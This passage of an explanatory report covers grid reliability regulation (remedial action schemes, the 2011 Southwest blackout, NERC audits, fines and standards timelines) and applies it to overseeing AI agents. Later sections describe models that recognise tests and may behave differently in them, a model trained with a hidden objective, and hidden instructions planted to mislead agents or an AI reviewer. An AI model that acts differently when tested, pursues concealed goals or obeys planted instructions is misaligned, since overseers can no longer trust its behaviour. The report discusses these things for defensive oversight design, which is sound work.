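| Two controllers, either of which can act | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Three controllers, two of which must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

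Henneberg and Erwin give two-out-of-three voting as an example of a design that guards against mistaken action. An owner can also design the scheme to disconnect more generation than necessary, so that it still works if one unit fails to disconnect.

The coordinator can exempt a scheme from both single-component tests by designating it "limited impact", a label separate from the impact ratings for computers. The scheme must not be able to cause or contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse on the bulk electric system, either by acting by mistake or by failing to act. For example, a scheme that disconnects a generator to relieve an overloaded line could qualify if studies show that any harm would stay local. NERC reasoned that meeting the tests would make such schemes more complex with little benefit.

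Bonneville and ITC, a transmission company, wanted NERC to add a definition of "limited impact" to its glossary. FERC declined, partly because schemes vary so much across the continent. That leaves much to the coordinator's judgement, whereas CIP-002 relies on fixed thresholds.

### Checks after approval

A scheme can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. For example, a scheme that cuts off power to a district in an emergency may disconnect too much if the district's demand has doubled since the scheme was designed. A planning coordinator, which studies the grid's longer-term needs, must therefore re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. The owner must test it at least every six years, or every twelve if it has limited impact. If a scheme operates correctly in a real emergency, that counts as a test of the parts that operated.

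After each operation, or each failure to operate when expected, the owner has 120 days to determine:

- whether conditions on the grid justified the action
- whether the scheme responded as designed
- whether it solved the problem
- whether it caused any harm

If the analysis finds a fault, the owner reports it and has six months to submit a plan for correcting it. The reliability coordinator also keeps a database of schemes, which lets it tell neighbouring companies about any that could affect them.

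*Standards Update*, a Texas RE presentation (Coyne, 2026), lists deadlines of January 1, 2026 for the first re-evaluation of existing schemes and January 1, 2027 for the first tests of schemes without the limited impact label.

### Two schemes in the 2011 blackout

On the hot afternoon of September 8, 2011, a major line in Arizona tripped. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico, had lost power. In a joint inquiry, FERC and NERC (2012) mainly blamed poor planning and operators' limited knowledge of conditions on their own and neighbouring networks. But two automatic schemes made the blackout much larger.

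The lost line had carried power west towards San Diego. More power now had to reach the city from the north, over five lines known as Path 44. A scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant would disconnect all five if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. Some of the power also moved through the Imperial Irrigation District's network, east of San Diego, and the utility's transformers and lines tripped one after another. The S Line connected this network to San Diego's. A second scheme protected one of the district's transformers from overloads caused by power arriving on that line.

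The last half-minute went as follows:

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:37:55 | Another line trips, so the district's southern network depends entirely on the S Line | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme disconnects 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme disconnects the S Line itself | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects Path 44 | None |

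San Diego and the areas still connected to it had far too little generation and lost power within seconds. Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they remained connected to the working network to the north.

The S Line scheme operated as its settings required. However, the transformer it protected was loaded to only 38% of its normal rating, and the transformer's own overload protection would not have disconnected it below 178%. The generators that the scheme disconnected were helping supply San Diego, so the city drew even more power over Path 44. In the inquiry's simulation, disconnecting the S Line but not the generators brought the current down to about 7,730 amps. The Imperial Irrigation District would still have lost power, but San Diego would probably have kept it.

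Nobody had checked how the schemes would work together. The district had supplied the S Line settings without comparing them with its own transformer protection. It had since added a transformer, so the S Line scheme may no longer have been necessary. But the western region classed it as a local scheme, so it received no periodic review. Southern California Edison classed the San Onofre scheme as a "safety net" and believed it did not have to study the scheme's effects. That scheme had never operated before, and no operator was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit.

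The San Onofre scheme could also have caused a blackout by operating in error on an ordinary day. The inquiry found that this was most likely when demand in the San Diego area exceeded 3,500 MW, as it had for 851 hours in 2010, or about 10% of the year.

FERC and NERC recommended that the owners coordinate both schemes with the surrounding protection systems. They also wanted regular reviews of every scheme, including local ones and safety nets, to check that it was still necessary and had no unintended effects. They asked the operators to consider switching off the San Onofre scheme until someone had verified that the risk of it operating accidentally was acceptable. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* reports 51 follow-up activities, scheduled for 2011 to 2015.

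PRC-012-2 now requires the studies that nobody had done in 2011. But it let existing schemes in the West's local class, which had included the S Line scheme, count as limited impact without a new application. A scheme with an outdated classification could therefore have kept its lighter treatment until its first re-evaluation, due by January 2026.

### Approving an agent's action

Neither PRC-012-2 nor the 2011 inquiry deals with AI agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference. NERC may address AI more directly soon. An August draft of its *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists AI tools among the main subjects of its work for those years.

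The payments company could use the same process for its server agent, approving one defined action at a time instead of the agent as a whole. For restarting a server, the checks might be:

| Check | What the company would require |
|---|---|
| Application | A description of when the agent may restart a server, such as when more than 5% of its payments fail for two minutes |
| Independent review | Approval from engineers who do not own the agent |
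| Failure to act | An ordinary program that alerts an engineer if the agent does nothing |
| Action by mistake | Proof that payments continue if the agent restarts a healthy server at the busiest time |
| Interactions | A list of everything else that can change the payment servers, and tests of how they work together |
| Review afterwards | A comparison of every restart, and every fault without one, with the approved conditions |

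Suppose the company has 12 servers that can each handle 1,000 payments a second, and traffic peaks at 10,500. With one server restarting, the others can handle 11,000, so a mistaken restart does little harm. With two restarting, capacity falls to 10,000 and payments start to fail at peak traffic. The approval therefore depends on the gateway allowing only one restart at a time and waiting for each server to recover before allowing the next. If peak traffic grows to 11,200, even one restart becomes unsafe, although nobody has changed the agent. The company should repeat the study whenever peak traffic approaches 11,000, without waiting for a fixed date.

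The company could also run three agents and act only when two agree. But the vote would add little protection if all three shared a model, because they could fail together. An agent and an ordinary program that checks the error rate would be more independent of each other.

A 120-day deadline for reviewing each event would be too slow for an agent that handles 50 faults a day, because it would handle 6,000 before the first review was due. Software could check each action within minutes and pass any unusual ones to an engineer. Frequent use would also soon give the company thousands of results to study, whereas the San Onofre scheme had no operating record until the day of the blackout.

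### When agents interact

Two agents can each do what their owners intended and still cause a failure together. Suppose the payments company also has a security agent that isolates any server whose traffic suddenly rises by more than 5%, which may be a sign of an attack. At peak, each of the 12 servers handles 875 payments a second. When the server agent restarts one, the load on each of the others rises to about 955, an increase of 9%, and the security agent isolates one of them. The remaining ten would then each have to handle 1,050, which is more than they can. Because their traffic has risen again, the security agent isolates another.

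Testing either agent alone would not reveal this problem. A company with 200 agents has 19,900 possible pairs, too many to study closely, but most of those agents don't interact. If only ten can affect the payment servers, the company has 45 pairs to study. To find those ten, it needs a record of what each agent can change, similar to the coordinator's database. The record should also include ordinary automatic programs, because a security program with the same 5% rule would cause the same failure.

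Testing pairs would still miss failures that involve three or more systems. The company could reduce that risk by having the gateway block any agent or program from taking a server out of service while another server is out. The security agent would then have to ask an engineer before isolating anything during a restart. The drawback is that a real attack might continue while the engineer decides.

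### An agent chooses its own actions

The owner of the 900 MW plant can test its scheme's logic completely because there are only eight cases. Each of the two lines is either working or not, and the plant's output is either above or below 600 MW. In each case, the scheme should either disconnect the unit or do nothing. Engineers cannot test an agent this completely, because its choices vary.

This also makes incidents harder to investigate. FERC and NERC could simulate the afternoon of the blackout, change one scheme's behaviour and see the effect. If investigators replayed an incident involving an AI agent, the agent might choose differently. They would need many runs just to estimate how often it would make the same mistake.

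Limiting the agent's actions restores part of the comparison. To test for mistakes, reviewers can assume that the agent takes the worst permitted action at the worst possible time, and check whether the company could tolerate the outcome. If the agent may only restart one server at a time, there are 12 possible actions, and engineers can try all of them at peak load. The test results hold whether the agent misreads a log or follows an attacker's hidden instruction. This partly answers Tom Alrich's objection that nobody can predict what a language model will do, because the test doesn't require a prediction.

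The number of cases grows quickly when the agent can do more. If it can change twelve configuration settings, each with ten possible values, there are a trillion combinations. If the gateway instead allowed only one change at a time from a standard configuration, and required the agent to restore that configuration before changing anything else, there would be at most 120 cases. The gateway would also have to limit how often the agent acts, because restarts that are harmless individually could disrupt payments if they continued all day.

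Some actions are too broad for this approach. "Send an email" is a single entry on a list of permissions, but the email could contain anything, including a customer's card details. Permission to run any code is broader still. A reviewer who assumed the worst would have to reject both permissions or require a person to check each use.

### What narrowing costs

If the company specified both the conditions and the action in advance, as engineers do for a remedial action scheme, it would hardly need an agent. An ordinary program can restart a server whenever its error rate passes 5%. The agent is useful mainly for faults that don't fit a simple rule.

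Suppose that, of the 50 faults a day, 40 need only a restart, seven need one of the approved setting changes, and three are new. If each fault that the agent cannot handle takes an engineer 30 minutes, the choices look like this:

| What the agent may do | Faults left for engineers | Engineers' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Restart servers only | 10 | 5 hours |
| Choose any approved action | 3 | 1.5 hours |
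| Try anything | 0, if it always succeeds | None |

The middle option saves most of the work while letting reviewers test the worst case. Unlimited freedom would save at most another 90 minutes, but nobody could say how much damage the agent might do. The tradeoff would be different for an agent that writes software or does research, because most of its tasks are new and a short list of permitted actions would prevent much of its useful work.

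The list could grow as the agent built up a record under an engineer's supervision, but each added action creates more interactions to test. Twenty actions form 190 pairs, and 40 form 780. This is another reason for the company to remove actions the agent no longer needs. It should first check that nothing else has come to depend on them, as PRC-012-2 requires when an owner retires a scheme.

A short list also makes it easier to change models. Under PRC-012-2, new logic requires a new review, and an agent's new model is arguably new logic. If a review took four months and the supplier released a model every two, the reviews would fall behind. But if the company approved restarts by assuming the agent would make the worst possible choice, the approval didn't depend on the old model's judgement, and the company would not have to repeat its study of what a mistaken restart could do. The new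 model would still need trials.

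## Audits, evidence and fines

The payments company can limit its server agent to one restart at a time and review every restart, but outsiders would have to trust that it does. A power company has to prove that it follows the Reliability Standards by keeping evidence and showing it to auditors from its Regional Entity. The company may have to pay a fine if the evidence is missing or reveals a violation.

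### How an audit works

A Regional Entity first assesses how much harm a company could do, given what it owns and operates, and how well the company's internal controls would catch a mistake. It then decides how often, how deeply and by what method to check the company, as NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)* explains. NERC's rules require an audit at least every three years for reliability coordinators, transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand. For other companies, the interval depends on risk. Between audits, the Regional Entity can make spot checks or ask a company to certify its own compliance.

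A typical audit has five steps:

1. The Regional Entity sends a notice about three months ahead. A template from MRO, the Midwest Reliability Organization, bases the scope on the company's risk and asks for evidence that gives "reasonable assurance" of compliance, which is less than proof.
2. The auditors request lists, such as everyone who has access to a control centre's servers.
3. They choose a sample from each list and ask for the details, such as who authorised each person and when that person finished training.
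4. They visit sites, interview staff and check that doors and computers match the documents.
5. They report possible violations to the enforcement staff.

Suppose the list contains 600 people and the auditors check 30 at random. If 30 people have no authorisation record, the auditors have a 79% chance of finding at least one of them. If only three lack a record, the chance falls to 14%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch common lapses but miss rare ones, even though an intruder may need only one forgotten account.

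The company uploads its documents to the Secure Evidence Locker. Network diagrams from many utilities, stored together, would be valuable to an attacker, so the regulator has to protect its own computers too. NERC postponed updates to Align, the companion system that tracks audits and violations, in July 2024 to improve security and testing, according to its *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025).

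### What auditors will look for in 2027

Every year NERC publishes a list of risks for the Regional Entities to prioritise. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* compares the new list, released on November 1, 2026, with the previous one. NERC cut the number of risk categories from seven to five, mainly by merging remote connections, suppliers and physical security into one called Security. The other four are equipment ratings, extreme weather, operators' communications, and changes in the mix of power sources and large users.

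Most of the CIP requirements on the list stay the same. NERC dropped CIP-012, which covers data passing between control centres. It added the basic requirement for an electronic security perimeter and the regular review of impact ratings. The problem of one control centre running plants for several companies moved to the Security category. The plan mentions the emergence of AI as one reason for concern about security. The list is only a guide for planning, and a Regional Entity does not have to cover all of it in every audit.

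### Reporting and repairing a violation

Companies find many violations themselves. A company that reports a violation must assess its risk, which ReliabilityFirst's *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) define as the likelihood of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The assessment affects how the Regional Entity handles the case and any fine. Companies that have shown they can judge risk well may be allowed to log minor violations instead of reporting each one separately.

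The company must then fix both the fault and its cause. If an engineer kept access after leaving, the company should close the account and find out why nobody told the security team. The Regional Entity checks the repair. In one case from the Northeast, which NERC (2019) filed with FERC, an audit found a violation of the CIP-002 rating standard. The violation ended in July 2018, the company completed its wider corrective work on December 14, and the Regional Entity verified that work four days later.

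NERC has two procedures for lower-risk violations that normally involve no fine. A compliance exception covers minimal risks, and "Find, Fix, Track and Report" can also cover some moderate ones. Most recorded violations now end without a fine, mainly as compliance exceptions. FERC and NERC reviewed both procedures in 2025 and found no problems, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). Their review is useful evidence, but it isn't independent, because NERC runs the procedures and FERC approved them.

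### How a fine is calculated

FERC's current rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, cap fines at $1,584,648 per violation per day. FERC set that limit in January 2025. Agencies normally raise such limits every year, but the government had no consumer price figure for October 2025. Another agency kept its 2025 limits, citing the missing figure and a memo from the White House budget office (Federal Register, 2026).

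Actual fines are far smaller. NERC's Sanction Guidelines start from a table that combines the requirement's violation risk factor with the breach's violation severity level. The table dates from when the legal maximum was $1 million a day:

| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$7,500 | $3,000–$15,000 | $5,000–$25,000 |
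| Medium | $2,000–$30,000 | $4,000–$100,000 | $6,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$335,000 |
| High | $4,000–$125,000 | $8,000–$300,000 | $12,000–$625,000 | $20,000–$1,000,000 |

Enforcement staff choose a starting amount within the range, considering the actual risk and how long the violation lasted. They then adjust it for the company's conduct. The guidelines list the factors but leave staff to judge how much each one counts, so the starting amount and percentages in this example are invented.

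Suppose a company left several former contractors with remote access for 14 months. The risk factor is medium and the severity high.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting amount, from a range of $6,000 to $200,000 | $120,000 |
| The company had a similar violation before (+25%) | +$30,000 |
| It reported this one itself (−20%) | −$24,000 |
| It cooperated and made repairs quickly (−15%) | −$18,000 |
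| It agreed to settle (−10%) | −$12,000 |
| Fine | $96,000 |

The same violation could cost more than $670 million at the daily maximum. The guidelines also aim to stop companies from profiting from violations. If the company had saved $150,000 by leaving a security job vacant, the enforcers could raise the fine above that amount.

The example also shows why a regulator might waive fines for companies that report themselves. If this company had kept quiet and an audit had later found the problem, it would have lost the discounts for self-reporting and cooperation, and the fine would have been $138,000. With a 40% chance of discovery, the expected fine for keeping quiet would be about $55,000, well below the $96,000 fine after self-reporting. A company that cared only about money would say nothing, unless it expected a much larger fine for concealment. The regulator can change this by auditing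 more, punishing concealment heavily or reducing fines for companies that report honestly.

Even violations that auditors discover may carry no fine. The Northeast violation lasted just over two years and was rated "high" for risk and "lower" for severity, a combination for which the table lists fines of $4,000 to $125,000. The company admitted the violation and settled for $0.

### 127 violations and a $10 million fine

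In January 2019, NERC asked FERC to approve a $10 million fine for a group of companies it did not name. CIO Dive reported that E&E News and The Wall Street Journal had identified the group as Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities. The largest fine previously made public for CIP violations was $2.7 million, which Pacific Gas and Electric had paid the year before over a data exposure.

The settlement covered 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. In its notice, NERC rated 13 of them as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, but considered them together to be a serious risk. It attributed them to a lack of oversight by managers, weak processes, poor training and missing internal controls. Duke had reported most of them itself. It was unclear whether any intruder had exploited the violations.

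In *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*, a former regulator named Shockley told E&E News that the company's approach was "ad hoc, informal, inconsistent, chaotic" and that the company had a "culture problem". The pattern matters more than most of the individual lapses. An auditor would probably treat one late password change as minor, but dozens of lapses across several departments suggest that nobody is in charge of security.

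The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation and equalled roughly 0.04% of Duke's 2018 revenue of about $24 billion. For a company that large, the publicity and the cost of repairs were probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

### Why violators' names are confidential

NERC had long withheld the names of companies that broke CIP standards. Michael Mabee, a campaigner for grid security, tried to obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. In a letter posted by Secure the Grid (2019), Mabee estimated that about 1,500 companies had gone unnamed and said the requests had revealed fewer than ten. FERC (2019) said it had to decide case by case whether to release names, considering factors such as the nature of the violation. That September it refused in ten cases.

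A month earlier, FERC and NERC staff had proposed a compromise. NERC would publish each violator's name, the standard it broke and the fine, but keep the details secret. In comments on the proposal, Mabee (2019) cited the Pacific Gas and Electric case, in which FERC had released the company's name only after an appeal. Mabee took the public comments and press coverage as proof of a legitimate public interest.

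In September 2020 the staffs reversed their position. They decided that even limited disclosure could help an attacker choose a target, so NERC should file CIP cases with FERC entirely in confidence and stop publishing redacted versions. NERC still publishes cases under its other standards.

Naming a violator creates a security risk while the weakness remains open, but the risk is much smaller once the Regional Entity has verified the repair. NERC could have published names after, say, a year. An attacker might still learn which companies had been careless, but so would customers, investors and state regulators. Under the present policy, outsiders cannot easily judge whether NERC treats companies consistently, and the regime loses the use of publicity, which probably hurt Duke more than its fine did.

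### Do audits and fines improve security?

Most of the available figures measure the programme's activity. NERC (2025) proposed tracking how promptly Regional Entities assess newly registered companies, how often their audits cover the year's priorities, whether they review internal controls, and how many violations they process relative to the number they receive. These measures could show that auditors are efficient, but not that intruders find it harder to get in.

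Violation counts are hard to interpret as well. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most-violated operations and planning standard accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Security may be the industry's weak point, or the CIP standards may create more items to record and more deadlines to miss. A rise in self-reports might be a good sign if companies were looking harder for violations.

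FERC's own audits are somewhat better evidence, because its staff examine the protections directly. In fiscal 2025, staff found that most of the protections met the standards, as Troutman Energy Report notes. But nobody knows what the same companies would have done without the standards, so none of these figures can isolate the effect of audits and fines.

Researchers could use the rating thresholds to measure the effect of stricter protection. A plant of 1,450 MW and a plant of 1,550 MW are much alike, but shared controls at the larger one may be rated medium and need far stricter protection. Researchers could hire testers to try to break into plants on both sides of the threshold and compare the results. They would need the companies' cooperation and confidential data, and they would have to allow for owners who had split up their controls to avoid the medium rating. Comparing actual attacks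 would be even harder, because successful ones are rare.

Critics say the standards lead companies to produce paperwork instead of security. A Texas case summarized by the law firm White & Case supports them. CIP-002 required the company to identify its critical systems from July 2016. By September 2019 it had drafted a process, approved a compliance programme, set up a committee and trained its staff, but it still had no final, approved list of those systems, and it paid no fine.

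Defenders can reply that the missing document was essential to security, since a company can't protect systems it has not identified. Records also help a new engineer understand why a firewall allows a particular connection, and staff can use them to find accounts left open after employees leave. This argument is convincing for records that people need to do their work, such as a list of accounts, but weaker for documents that staff write only for the auditor. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether anyone would notice a missing record before the next audit.

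### The records an auditor of agents would need

None of these rules requires audits of AI agents, but the payments company could keep the same kind of evidence. Suppose card payments fail for 20 minutes after its server agent changes a setting at 3:10 a.m. An auditor who arrives six months later would need these records to find out why:

| Record | What it should contain | What the auditor could learn |
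|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Each grant, its limits, who signed it and when it expired | Whether the agent was allowed to change that setting |
| Actions | Every request to the gateway, the gateway's response and the result | What changed, and whether the gateway had blocked earlier attempts |
| Model and instructions | The model version, the full instructions, and the date and test results of every change | Whether the fault began with an update |
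| Inputs | The logs, messages and documents the agent read before acting | Whether bad data or a hidden instruction led to the change |
| Human approvals | Who approved the action, what they saw and how long they took | Whether anyone really checked it |
| Changes to the controls | Every edit to the gateway's limits and every exception | Whether somebody had recently widened the limits |

Most companies would find it easy to record approvals but harder to make the record useful. If an auditor sees in the log that an engineer approved all 300 requests in a shift and spent only ten minutes in total, an average of two seconds each, the auditor knows that the approvals gave little protection.

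In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann recommends similar evidence for power companies that use AI in their compliance work. It includes an inventory entry, a named owner, access lists, test records and a version history. The suggestions come from a company that sells compliance services. They suit an AI tool that sorts documents, but an agent that takes actions also needs a full record of those actions and its inputs.

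The inputs may contain customers' names and card numbers, so the company should mask these before storing them and limit who can read the rest. It also has to decide how long to keep the records. If audits come every three years, software that deletes logs after 90 days would leave auditors without records for most of the period. The company could keep the actions and approvals for all three years and the bulky inputs for one, except inputs linked to an incident, which it would keep longer.

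### Sampling millions of actions

Suppose the company's refund agents issue a million refunds a month. Software can check every refund against fixed rules, such as a requirement that the agent held a valid permission. For these rules, the auditor can test whether the checking program works instead of sampling refunds.

Judgement is harder to check, because somebody has to read the conversations to learn whether customers deserved their refunds. If an auditor reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of refunds were wrong. With a million refunds a month, almost 1,000 of them could still be wrong.

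The auditor can find more errors by sampling the periods and actions where trouble is most likely. Suppose an update introduced a faulty model that ran for two days in a 30-day month, and 2% of its refunds were wrong. A random sample of 1,000 refunds from the whole month would include about 67 from those two days, and would have a 26% chance of including none of the wrong ones. A sample of 1,000 from those two days alone would contain about 20 wrong refunds.

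High-impact actions can all be reviewed, rather than sampled, if they are rare enough. The server agent changes about seven settings a day, or 210 a month, so an engineer who spent five minutes on each could review them all in under 18 hours. The auditor should still draw part of the sample at random from ordinary refunds. Otherwise, anyone who knew which cases the auditor looks for could avoid them.

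### Protecting the records from the agent

The gateway should write the log where the agent cannot alter it. To make any later changes visible, the company can include in each entry a fingerprint, which is a short code that software calculates from the text of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and that person would have to recalculate the fingerprint in every later entry to hide the change. The company could also send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every night. Even a dishonest administrator who rewrote the whole log could not then make it match the auditor's copy.

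Fingerprints do not reveal actions that never reached the log, so the auditor has to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor the gateway controls. If the gateway recorded 8,412 refunds on Tuesday and the bank paid 8,415, three refunds bypassed the gateway or the log lost them. A daily comparison would find the difference the next morning.

### Agents that behave differently in tests

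A power company has about three months to tidy up before an audit. This does limited harm, because auditors ask for records from the whole period since the previous audit. An AI agent poses a different problem if its model can detect that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become far more capable since then. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but an auditor can't assume that it will behave as it does in real use.

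The company can check test results against live records. Suppose the server agent took no dangerous actions in 30,000 simulated faults, but the gateway blocked six in the agent's first 18,000 live faults. If the true rate were the same in both settings, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of all six occurring in live faults. The model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have been too easy. Either way, the company should stop relying on them and narrow the agent's permissions.

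The auditor can also hide tests in the agent's ordinary work. Test customers could request refunds they are not owed, using accounts and orders that look real. The company would have to keep the list of test accounts from the agent and cancel any payments the tests produced. Hidden tests work well for refunds but are riskier for payment servers, where a realistic test fault could cause an actual failure.

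What an audit can find also depends on the auditor's access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages and read the replies, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but most customers and any auditors they hire have only the fourth team's level of access. They would have to rely on the supplier for deeper checks and on their own gateway to limit the damage.

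### Using AI to audit agents

AI could read far more than human auditors can. According to Schlottmann, NERC told the US Department of Energy that it and the Regional Entities might consider using AI to review the large volumes of evidence they receive, and that companies could use AI to find and report their own violations.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads all one million refund conversations from a month in which 1,000 refunds were wrong. If it flags 95% of the wrong refunds and 1% of the correct ones, it will flag 950 wrong refunds and 9,990 correct ones. Fewer than one flag in eleven would identify a real error, so the company should not punish anyone or reverse a payment based on a flag alone. But people would have to read only the 10,940 flagged conversations to find nearly all the errors.

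This works only if the reviewer's mistakes differ from the agents'. If the two share a model, an argument that fools a refund agent may also fool the reviewer. A customer could also hide a message meant for the reviewer, such as a false note that a manager had approved the refund. The company should use a different model for the reviewer, give it no power to change anything, and test it every month by planting known errors. If it finds 190 of 200 planted errors in March but only 150 in April, the auditors learn of the decline before they rely on its April results.

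People should also read a random sample of the conversations the AI did not flag, because planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of. Schlottmann recommends keeping a record of what an AI tool examined, what it produced and who reviewed the results before anyone relied on them. Auditors who use AI would then leave the same kind of record as the agents they audit.

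## How long it takes to write and change a grid standard

Auditors check a power company against the standards in force at the time, even if the technology has changed since NERC wrote them. The payments company can rewrite its own policy for the server agent in an afternoon. A rule for a whole industry takes longer because the companies it will bind have a right to comment on it and, for grid standards, to vote on it.

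### From request to binding rule

Section 215 requires NERC to give notice, take public comment and balance competing interests when it writes standards. CIP-015-2, which extends network monitoring to login and door-access systems, went through every step. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, gives most of the dates:

1. FERC ordered the change in June 2025, and NERC's Standards Committee accepted a formal request for it on July 16.
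2. A drafting team, made up largely of industry volunteers, wrote the text and a plan for phasing it in.
3. NERC took comments for 45 days, ending on January 16, 2026, and held a first ballot.
4. Voters approved the standard in a final ballot that closed on March 5.
5. NERC's board adopted it on June 17.
6. FERC approved it on August 10.
7. Companies must start monitoring the first of the added systems on October 1, 2029.

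FERC's order and its approval were less than 14 months apart, but companies then got more than three years to comply.

The voters belong to ten industry segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. A ballot is valid if at least 75% of the registered voters take part. NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment and averages these shares, and the standard passes if the average is at least two-thirds. A segment with fewer than ten votes gets a tenth of a full segment's weight for each vote.

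Suppose only two segments vote. The 100 transmission owners split evenly, and ten large customers vote nine to one in favour. 54% of the voters approve, but average approval across the two segments is 70%, so the standard passes. Averaging stops the largest segment from outvoting everyone else. However, a big utility that owns lines, runs plants, serves homes and trades power can vote in four segments.

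FERC can set a deadline when it orders a standard or sends one back, though it cannot write one itself. It can also approve a standard and order improvements at the same time, as it did with the first version of CIP-015. Companies then prepare for the approved version while NERC works on the improvements.

If voters reject a standard that the grid needs, NERC's board can bypass them. The board used section 321 of NERC's rules to send FERC a cold-weather standard without ballot approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*.

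### Where the time goes

Recent ballots show how long companies can take to agree:

| Standard | First ballot | Latest ballot in the June 2026 board papers |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-014-4, physical security | 12% in favour, July 2024 | 79%, May 2026 (the fourth ballot) |
| EOP-004-5, reporting of disturbances | 32%, September 2023 | 91%, January 2026 |
| CIP-015-2, network monitoring | 84%, January 2026 | 87%, March 2026 |

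CIP-015-2 was the only one of the three that FERC had ordered NERC to write by a fixed date. The deadline may have encouraged companies to vote yes, but CIP-015-2 also extended a standard they already knew, so the comparison is weak evidence that deadlines increase support.

Work on a standard can also be slow to begin. NERC published a report in November 2020 after several large losses of solar power. Companies did not have to report such losses because NERC's reporting thresholds suited big conventional plants. NERC did not start work on the reporting standard EOP-004-5 until May 2023, and its board adopted the standard on June 17, 2026, more than five years after the report.

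### Two timelines

The virtualization rules took much longer. NERC's drafting project on the CIP standards began in 2016 and covered virtualization among other subjects. In 2020 FERC asked the public about virtualization and cloud computing. NERC filed the revised standards in July 2024 and corrected several of them in May 2025. FERC proposed to approve them in September 2025 and did so in March 2026. The order took effect on May 26. The standards become binding on July 1, 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter after a 24-month waiting period.

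FERC's 20-month review was not all wasted time. It led to the duty to report exceptions, which NERC's draft had lacked.

NERC moved much faster on data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which it calls computational loads. When the voltage dips, many of these sites disconnect from the grid to protect their equipment. If enough disconnect at once, power plants suddenly produce far more than customers use, and voltage and frequency can swing. NERC had studied such events since 2022, but it could not regulate the sites because they were not on its register.

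| Stage | Virtualization | Computational loads |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting project begins | 2016 | March 18, 2026 |
| NERC files with FERC | July 10, 2024 | November 2026 |
| FERC approves | March 19, 2026 | No decision by early December 2026 |
| Standards become binding | July 1, 2028 | Depends on FERC's decision |
| Size of the package | 11 revised standards, 22 new or revised definitions | Three new standards and two revised ones in the August draft |

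From the start of drafting to the filing with FERC, the first project took about eight years and the second about eight months.

### From an alert to a ballot

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, as an interim measure while it was still writing binding standards (NERC, 2026). The alert listed seven "essential actions" on matters such as how to model large computing sites and test them before they connect. A standard would require companies to take these actions, whereas the alert only requires them to tell NERC how they have responded. NERC showed a draft to industry groups on April 7 and published the alert 27 days later. Because data centres were not on the register, NERC addressed the alert to the companies that connect them and run the grid around them.

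NERC also had to decide which sites to register. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that in April NERC proposed to cover sites that use at least 20 MW and connect at 60 kV. After comments from industry, it raised the thresholds on August 19 to 50 MW and 100 kV. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) explains that NERC also split the single category into owners and operators so each could have its own duties. The higher threshold spares smaller sites the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt 40 separate sites of 45 MW each, which together use 1,800 MW.

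An incident that summer made the work more urgent. On July 22, after an ordinary fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia, about 3,800 MW of demand dropped off the grid run by PJM, which covers Virginia and other eastern states. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, against a 30-minute limit, and reported no significant harm to reliability. It also began considering its own rules on when data centres must stay connected.

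On August 13, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, asked the heads of power companies to help pass the standards on the first ballot. Companies had until September 3 to register for a vote that began on September 9. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards had passed their final ballot by October 15. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

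### Why the second project was faster

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, an order dated July 16, 2026, required NERC to file the first standards by December 31. The commissioners wanted more certainty than a voluntary schedule could offer. NERC had already chosen that date in March, so the order made an existing plan binding.

Deadlines are also less effective when the subject is large. In 2023 FERC ordered standards for solar, wind and battery plants, and it let NERC file them in three groups because there was so much to write. NERC filed the second group in November 2025 (FERC, 2026), and drafters were still working on the last group in August 2026.

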